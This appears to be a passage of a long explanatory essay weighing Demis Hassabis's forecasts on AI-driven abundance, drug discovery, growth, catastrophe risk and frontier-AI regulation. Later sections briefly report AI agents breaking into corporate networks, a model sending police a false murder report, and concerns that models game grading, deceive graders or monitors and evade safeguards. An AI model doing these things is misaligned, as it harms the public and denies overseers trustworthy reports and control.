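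The materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list in 2024 and found scant evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many were variations on familiar compounds, and some contained radioactive elements too scarce to be practical. A similar dispute arose over a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, whose team reported making 41 new compounds in 17 days. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues re-examined the data and concluded that the team had made no new compounds. The predictions had assigned each kind of atom its own place in the crystal, but in many of the samples different kinds of atoms probably shared places, which would make those samples compounds that chemists already knew.

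Stability is also only the first requirement. A battery material has to survive thousands of charges, and no theory reliably predicts which compounds will superconduct at high temperatures, so it is hard to meet Hassabis's own condition of a clear objective to optimise. Solar panels and batteries have become roughly 90% cheaper since 2010, mostly through mass production and ordinary engineering, so cheap energy may arrive without the breakthroughs on his list.

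### What free energy would do to the price of water

Hassabis said that desalination is so expensive that only fairly wealthy countries, such as Singapore and Israel, use it. He said any country with a coast could use it if energy were cheap.

Most new desalination plants use reverse osmosis, which forces seawater through a membrane that holds back the salt. A modern plant uses about 3 to 4 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre of fresh water. The physical minimum is about 1 if the plant turns half of its seawater into fresh water, so better membranes can save only part of the energy. If a plant uses 3.5 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre, pays 7 cents for each and sells the water at 70 cents per cubic metre, electricity accounts for 24.5 cents of the price, or 35%. With free electricity, the water would still cost about 45 cents to cover construction, membranes, chemicals and staff.

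Either price is affordable for most households. A person who uses 100 litres a day would pay about $26 a year at the first price and $17 at the second, plus the cost of pipes. Middle-income countries such as Algeria and Morocco are already building large desalination plants. Farming, which accounts for about 70% of the fresh water people withdraw, is a harder case. Growing a tonne of wheat takes about 1,000 cubic metres of water. Even with free electricity, desalinating that much would cost about $450, roughly twice what the wheat sells for. Free energy would directly cut the cost of desalination by only about a third, though in the long run it would also make steel and chemicals cheaper and let engineers build simpler, less energy-efficient plants.

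Free energy would do even less for rockets. Hassabis suggested splitting seawater into hydrogen and oxygen for fuel, which together with Elon Musk's reusable rockets could provide something like a bus service to space. Musk's company SpaceX burns kerosene or methane in its rockets, so it would first have to combine the hydrogen with carbon dioxide to make methane. Propellant for a Falcon 9 costs a few hundred thousand dollars and a launch sells for about $70 million, so free propellant would cut the price by less than 1%. Free propellant would matter more if rockets became as reusable as airliners. In 2019 Musk said that a flight of the larger Starship might eventually cost $2 million, including $900,000 for propellant.

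Asteroid mining, Hassabis's next step, has much further to go. NASA's OSIRIS-REx mission cost more than $1 billion and brought back 122 grams of an asteroid in 2023. In *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"*, Wilkins (2025) quotes Hassabis as saying that an era of travel to the stars would begin in 2030. Wilkins was unconvinced, and launch costs are a good reason for doubt.

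Hassabis gave Fridman a longer timescale, saying he would not be that surprised if civilisation reached type one on the Kardashev scale within a century. Astronomers often put that level at 10^16 watts. People now use about 2 × 10^13 watts, so energy use would have to grow by 6.4% a year for 100 years. Nearly all of that energy ends up as heat. Spread over the Earth's surface, 10^16 watts is about 20 watts per square metre, around five times the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Fusion plants on the ground could not supply that much without overheating the planet, so most of the growth would have to happen in space.

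### The virtual cell and new medicines

For about 25 years, Hassabis has wanted to simulate a whole cell, so that biologists could run most of their experiments on a computer and check the results in the laboratory. He hopes this would make experiments a hundred times faster. He would begin with yeast, a single-celled organism, and model its proteins but not their individual atoms. Because processes in a cell run at very different speeds, he expects to need several linked simulations.

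AlphaFold 3 predicts how pairs of molecules fit together. The next step would be to model a pathway, a chain of interactions such as one involved in cancer, and then a whole cell. Yeast has about 6,000 kinds of protein, which could form 18 million pairs and 36 billion groups of three. Most of these combinations never interact, and AI is well suited to searching for the ones that do. However, biologists have no record of how whole cells change over time that compares with the Protein Data Bank's record of protein shapes.

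In 2012, Markus Covert's group at Stanford simulated a bacterium with 525 genes by combining 28 separate models built from hundreds of published papers. Models trained on data could avoid much of this work, but early results were disappointing. In 2025, Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders tested several of them on predicting how cells respond when researchers alter their genes. None did better than very simple methods, such as adding up the effects of altering each gene separately.

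Drug design is closer to practical use. Hassabis also runs Isomorphic Labs, which grew out of AlphaFold and aims to "solve all disease". In February 2026, the company reported that its drug design engine was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test of how potential drugs fit onto proteins. It raised $2.1 billion in May and $5 billion in November, the year's two largest cash infusions in biotech according to *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise* (Jensen, 2026).

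Isomorphic Labs' clinical trials are behind schedule. Hassabis had said that AI-designed drugs would be in trials by the end of 2025. In January 2026 he moved the date to the end of 2026, according to Reuters' *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (2026). Quartz (2026) reports that he said he "misspoke" and had meant preclinical work, which comes before tests in people. On 17 November, the company announced positive preclinical results and said it was still driving its first programmes "towards clinical trials" (Isomorphic Labs, 2026).

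Another company is further along. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) gave the first patient a dose in what it calls the world's first Phase 3 trial of a drug driven by generative AI. The drug, rentosertib, is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. AI helped choose the drug's target protein and design the molecule. In an earlier trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. With so few patients, this is only a promising sign. According to 金融界's *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026), the new trial will enrol 320 patients at 47 centres in China and compare the drug with a placebo over 52 weeks, mainly by how fast lung capacity declines.

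By October 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The closest was zasocitinib, with a decision due in early 2027, but its discoverers combined machine learning with physics-based simulation, and people dispute whether it counts as an AI drug. For drugs in general, the tracker gives pass rates of about 70% in Phase 1, 33% in Phase 2 and 25% to 30% in Phase 3, so only six or seven in a hundred pass all three.

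These odds matter more than the speed of discovery. Suppose finding a drug takes five years and testing it in people takes seven. If AI made the first stage a hundred times faster, the total would fall from twelve years to just over seven. But if AI chose drugs well enough to raise the Phase 2 pass rate from 33% to 66%, twice as many candidates would succeed. A virtual cell that could predict which drugs will fail would therefore be valuable even if trials took just as long.

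### Ten times the Industrial Revolution

Hassabis expects AI to have perhaps ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution, in about ten years rather than a hundred. He did not say how he would measure impact. Output per person in Britain very roughly doubled in the century after 1760, and doubling it in ten years would take growth of about 7% a year. If "ten times the impact" means ten times the gain, output per person would have to reach eleven times its starting level, which would take growth of 27% a year. No country at the technological frontier has sustained even 7%. China grew faster than that for decades, but it was catching up with technology that already existed elsewhere.

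American productivity has shown no such jump so far. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year before. At that rate, output per hour would take 33 years to double. This is weak evidence against a forecast about the next decade, since new technology often takes time to raise measured productivity. Factories had used electric motors for decades before American productivity surged in the 1920s.

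The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones give a more basic reason for doubt in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. In their model, production consists of many tasks that are hard to substitute for one another. As AI makes some tasks very cheap, the slowest remaining ones limit the whole economy's growth. In the simplest case, every product needs a fixed amount of each task, AI does a share s of the work at no cost, and people move to the work that remains. Output then rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s), so AI has to take over half of all work to double output and 91% to raise it elevenfold.

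The usual reply is that AI will also automate research and find ways to speed up the slow tasks. Whether that is enough depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Suppose technology improves at a rate proportional to S/A^β, where A is the level of technology, S is the amount of research and β measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances. If AI does the research and S rises in proportion to A, the rate of improvement is proportional to A^(1−β). Progress then speeds up if β is below 1 and slows if it is above 1.

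In 2020, Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb estimated β at about 0.2 for computer chips but about 3 for the American economy as a whole. On those figures, automated research could bring explosive progress in computing without doing the same for the economy. The estimates don't rule out Hassabis's forecast, because they come from a period when people did the research and because companies could buy computers fast enough for S to outgrow A. But they make it more likely that the speed-up would reach software long before it reached housing or hospitals.

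### Who gets a share

Hassabis calls the result radical abundance, a phrase the engineer Eric Drexler had already used as the title of a 2013 book about machines that would build products with atomic precision from cheap raw materials. Hassabis's version of abundance starts with energy instead of manufacturing.

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Hassabis said the first task was to create abundance, so that there is something to share, and the second was to distribute it. He suggested "universal basic provision", perhaps as services, and said people who wanted more could still earn it with rare skills. He also urged economists and philosophers to start work on the question now. A payment of $12,000 a year to every American adult would cost about $3.2 trillion, or roughly 10% of national output. Growth would reduce that share, to about 5% if output doubled.

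But having enough for everyone does not guarantee that everyone gets some. The world's food supply already provides about 3,000 kilocalories per person per day, yet the United Nations estimated that about 670 million people went hungry in 2024. It may also be a mistake to wait for abundance before deciding how to distribute it. Workers can bargain for a share of output today partly because employers need them. If AI did most of the work, the owners of the computers and power plants would have less reason to share generously, so it may be easier to settle the rules beforehand.

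In the United States, labour's share of income is already falling. Employee pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. International Business Times reported in December that 2026 was on track to be the first year with a share below half since records began in 1929. The decline started long before modern AI, so AI cannot be the whole explanation. A smaller share can still mean higher pay if output grows fast enough. If output doubled while labour's share fell from 50% to 30%, total pay would rise by 20%. With output growing at 2.1% a year, that rise would take 33 years.

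Some goods would also stay scarce no matter how cheap energy became. Hassabis included land among the shortages that abundance would ease, and cheap power could free some farmland by making more indoor farming practical, but it could not create more space in central London. In 1976 the economist Fred Hirsch called such things positional goods, because not everyone can have the best location or the highest status. As other goods became cheaper, people would have more money to bid for positional goods, whose prices would probably rise.

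## The risk of catastrophe, and why he gives no number

Near the end of the interview, Fridman asked Hassabis for his p(doom), his estimate of the probability that AI leads to human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Hassabis said he had no number, because one "would imply a level of precision that is not there". He said only that the risk is "definitely non-zero" and "probably non-negligible", which he found sobering in itself.

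### Why 50% for AGI and no figure for catastrophe

About an hour earlier, Hassabis had given a 50% chance of AGI by 2030, which is also an unprecedented event with a disputed definition. If deep uncertainty ruled out numbers, it would rule out that one too. A probability can also be a rough estimate. In 2023 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, published several probabilities of his own, including 22% for an AI takeover. He explained that they were best guesses meant to communicate what he believed, and that they didn't come from a calibrated model.

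The best reply is that forecasters have much better evidence about AGI than about human extinction. They can watch trends in computing power and test scores, and within a few years they will know whether they were right. Nobody has a track record of predicting extinction. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that there are no similar past events to count and no tested theory to calculate from, which leaves only personal judgment.

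Errors also multiply when a catastrophe requires several steps. Suppose it happens only if people lose control of an AGI, fail to notice in time and then cannot recover. If each step has a chance of between 10% and 50%, given the steps before it, the chance of all three is between 0.1% and 12.5%, a 125-fold range. The risk also depends on what AI companies and governments do, so Hassabis would partly be forecasting his own decisions.

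This is a good reason not to give a single figure, but it doesn't rule out a range. "Non-negligible" is already a very vague range. Two people who put the risk at 0.5% and 30% could both use the word, yet they should probably want different policies.

### The case for cautious optimism

Hassabis says nobody knows how capable AI will become, how fast it will improve or how easy it will be to control. He says it could end disease and scarcity or bring catastrophe. He also doubts that people can solve other problems, such as climate change, ageing and limited resources, without something like AI. He concludes that the only rational approach is "to proceed with cautious optimism", which means developing AI while doing much more research on its risks.

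Uncertainty and high stakes are at least as good a reason to delay as to go ahead. Most of the benefits would still be available after a few more years of research, whereas extinction is permanent. The case for going ahead therefore depends mainly on the other problems. Delay would do harm, because about 60 million people die each year, many from diseases of ageing that AI might help to cure. But ageing does not threaten humanity's survival, and by some estimates climate change is much less likely to do so than AI. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about 1 in 1,000 from climate change and 1 in 10 from AI.

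Whether it is better to build AGI now or wait can depend on the probability of catastrophe, which Hassabis declines to estimate. Suppose a good outcome is worth 100 and a catastrophe −900, and let p be the chance of catastrophe if companies build AGI now. Suppose also that waiting five years would halve this chance but reduce the value of a good outcome to 95, because the benefits would arrive later. The expected value of building now is 100(1 − p) − 900p, and the expected value of waiting is 95(1 − p/2) − 900(p/2).

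| Chance of catastrophe if built now | Value of building now | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 98 | 94 |
| 1% | 90 | 90 |
| 10% | 0 | 45 |

Waiting is better than building now only if p is above about 1%. The values are only illustrative, and a higher cost of delay would raise this threshold. The threshold depends just as much on how far waiting reduces the risk. If rivals carried on and the delay cut the risk by only a tenth, the threshold would be about 5%. If the delay gave the lead to a less careful developer, it could increase the risk, and then waiting would be worse at any value of p.

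Hassabis's premises are therefore compatible with either choice. "Cautious optimism" describes an attitude that people on both sides of the threshold could share.

### How high other people put the risk

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked people with excellent forecasting records to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Their median answer was 0.38%, while the study's AI experts gave a median of 3%. In a larger survey the following year, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers about extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and the median answer was 5%. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, said in December 2024 that AI had a 10% to 20% chance of wiping out humanity within 30 years.

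In the example above, only the first of these estimates would favour building now, and it is also the one that AI progress has most clearly undermined. The forecasters who made it gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI did so in July 2025. Faster progress leaves less time to make AI safe, though underestimating its speed doesn't prove that the forecasters also underestimated the danger of AI.

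Christiano and Hinton both sounded more alarmed by November 2026. Forbes Australia reported that month, in *'Sock puppets': the Hinton Lectures ring a three-year alarm bell*, that Christiano saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Hinton said that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to control it.

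The computer scientist Yann LeCun thinks such fears are badly overstated. He argues that the desire to dominate comes from our evolution as social animals, not from intelligence, and that engineers can give machines safer goals. Christiano's worry still stands, because a system trained to get high scores could have reason to deceive its graders even without wanting power. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to adopt AI slowly in high-stakes work, which would give people time to limit what systems may do and to fix failures. That depends on companies staying patient despite competition, and Hassabis describes AI development as an extremely intense race.

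The dispute has also become political. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported in September 2026 that President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns. Days earlier, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives".

### Misuse and loss of control

Fridman asked whether Hassabis worried more about people abusing AI or about AI itself. Hassabis said the two dangers operate over different timescales and are equally important.

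Misuse is the more familiar danger. A system that helps a biologist design a vaccine might also help a terrorist design a pathogen. Hassabis strongly favours open science, and DeepMind gave AlphaFold away. But he said he had heard no clear solution for keeping powerful systems from criminals and rogue states while letting other people build on them. Models that anyone can download make this especially hard, because a developer cannot recall them. He told Axios in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) that within 18 months such models could have today's hacking abilities and far more dangerous biological and nuclear ones.

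Loss of control means an autonomous system goes beyond the limits its developers set. Small examples had already occurred by October 2026. InternetUA's *Глава Google DeepMind попередив про загрозу масштабних кібератак за допомогою ШІ* (2026) mentions AI agents that broke into corporate networks, including that of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. It also mentions an Anthropic model that sent the police a false report of a murder.

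Hassabis calls the two dangers "interlocking". AI could give early warning of biological or nuclear misuse, but only if the monitoring AI is reliable. If one monitor misses 5% of dangerous requests, adding a second that is equally good and fails independently would reduce the misses to 0.25%. But if both learned from similar data, they may miss the same requests, and the second would add little. A monitor that deceived its developers could be worse than none, because people would relax their own checks.

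People can check a monitor more easily if they can read its reasoning. In an essay for the DeepMind Institute, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan argue that developers should preserve models' written reasoning so that people can watch it for scheming and deception. This safeguard works only if the written reasoning reflects how the model reaches its decisions.

### More research and a CERN for AGI

Hassabis said that research to define and address the risks probably needed to increase tenfold as AGI came closer, but he gave no baseline. Ten times as much effort would not necessarily produce answers ten times as fast, since researchers may have to wait for more capable models to study some failures. Extra money will not be enough if companies build those models before anyone understands the current ones.

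Hassabis hoped leading scientists would complete the final steps to AGI together in an international project like CERN, the particle physics laboratory. They would make sure the AGI was safe before releasing it. Fridman had asked about a new Manhattan Project, in which states would compete to turn AI into a weapon, and Hassabis said that would be very dangerous.

CERN is a difficult model to copy. Its twelve founding states gave up little of commercial or military value by agreeing to study particles together. AI companies would have to share their most valuable technology just as it was about to become far more valuable. Someone would also have to decide when the final steps had begun. Hassabis acknowledged that the geopolitical climate made cooperation hard, and hoped that scientists would at least stay in touch.

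He also said that safety might require China and the United States to agree on some basic standards. Such an agreement is more realistic than a shared laboratory, because each country could keep its own models and companies. Each would still need a way to verify that the other was applying the standards, particularly to systems that never left a company's or an army's computers.

### The July 2026 proposal

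A year after the interview, Hassabis published a more detailed plan that one country could start by itself. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed an American standards body to test the most capable AI models. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation, funded by the securities industry, that regulates brokers under government oversight.

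The body would set thresholds on several benchmarks, and any model that reached them would count as a frontier model, whether it was foreign or domestic, open or closed. Less capable models from start-ups or universities would be exempt. At first, companies would voluntarily share their frontier models up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to bypass safeguards. They would update the tests perhaps every quarter and eventually write their own secret ones, so that companies could not train for them. Once the process worked well, frontier models would have to pass it before companies could deploy them in the United States.

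Hassabis repeated the argument for cautious optimism but now drew a stronger conclusion from it. He wrote that the technology was advancing faster than people's understanding of it and that the field was not giving itself enough time. If the danger became serious enough, the standards body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies. This could allow companies that might hesitate to stop alone to do so together, and government oversight could help them avoid breaking competition law.

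He told Axios that he wanted the body running before the end of 2026 and that the Trump administration's response had been very positive. In June the administration had used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call". Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a book on DeepMind, also sees American action as the starting point. In Chatham House's *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (2026), he explains why Europe will have to follow the United States.

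The plan has some gaps. Testing before release would not prevent harm that a model causes earlier inside the company, where developers may already be using it to write code or improve other models. Hassabis mentions self-improving systems among the coming dangers, and those are the systems most likely to do important work before release. If the thresholds that define a frontier model rise as AI improves, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might become exempt simply because better models exist. Banning a foreign open model from the American market would not stop criminals from downloading it.

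### Who should pay for the regulator

Hassabis expects most of the money to come from industry because the body would need top researchers and enough computing power for large-scale tests. Governments struggle to match AI companies' salaries, and charging the companies fees would spare taxpayers the cost. Industry funding is also common elsewhere. For example, companies' fees provide nearly half the budget of the US Food and Drug Administration, which still rejects some of their drugs.

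A regulator may be lenient with the companies that pay for it, and FINRA's history gives some reason for concern. In 1996 the Securities and Exchange Commission censured FINRA's predecessor, which owned the Nasdaq stock market, for failing to police dealers there properly. The AI version could be more vulnerable. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, so few can threaten its budget, but if five AI companies paid equal shares, each would provide 20%. Hassabis told Axios that independent members should form a majority of the board. Fees fixed by law would also help, because a company could not withhold money after an unwelcome result.

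Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that could block unsafe models. Public funding alone would not make it independent. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes of the plane. An agency without enough experts of its own would have to rely on AI companies in the same way, so Hassabis is right to insist on technical staff and computing power. But a public authority should probably make the final decision to block a model, since a body funded by the companies has more reason to avoid delays that cost them money.

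### From September's slowdown call to December

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay calling on companies to slow AI development. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed within hours. Hassabis wrote that evening that the essay "points towards the right path forward", but that the details needed work.

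David Sacks, a former Trump official, replied that slowing down would let America's adversaries catch up. He challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their call was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to shape rules in their own favour. Amodei partly accepted the point about adversaries. He wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states, because Chinese projects would pull ahead if they slowed any further. A five-year wait like the one in the example would therefore need China's cooperation, so the common standards Hassabis hopes for are central to any long slowdown.

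Four days later, Google and Google DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute, a forum for ideas about AGI's effects on society. Curi (2026), in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*, reports that DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg leads it as managing editor, alongside Hassabis and Google's James Manyika. Its first essays covered economic policy, human flourishing and the monitoring of AI reasoning. According to its website, they do not represent Google's official view. The institute may broaden the debate, but it does not provide the outside testing that Hassabis proposed in July.

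At a summit in Dublin on 14 October, Hassabis called the year's AI hacking incidents "early warning shots", according to The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026). He said today's systems were not yet powerful enough to cause major damage. But ABC Color's *Agentes de IA podrían causar “incidentes graves" en uno o dos años* (2026) reports that he warned serious incidents could follow within one or two years unless companies and governments improved security. Unlike his statement about catastrophe, this forecast has a date and a fairly clear outcome, so people can check it.

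He also urged the industry to learn from safety practices in nuclear power and biology. The Irish Times' *AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry* (2026) reports that he wanted a balance between regulation and opportunity. According to InternetUA, he supported an international standards body whose certification would be proportionate to the risks and could adapt quickly as the technology changed. But he had not signed a letter in which more than 400 scientists called for such restrictions.

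Google also did not join the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among the signers, The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). The signers promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to have outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Google's absence is weak evidence about Hassabis's own views, since he does not run the company and signing would have committed it to little. On 1 December he publicly backed the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, on the need to govern AI, and called regulation and governance very important, according to 新浪网's *谷歌DeepMind哈萨比斯力挺英国首相，呼吁全球共管AI风险* (2026).
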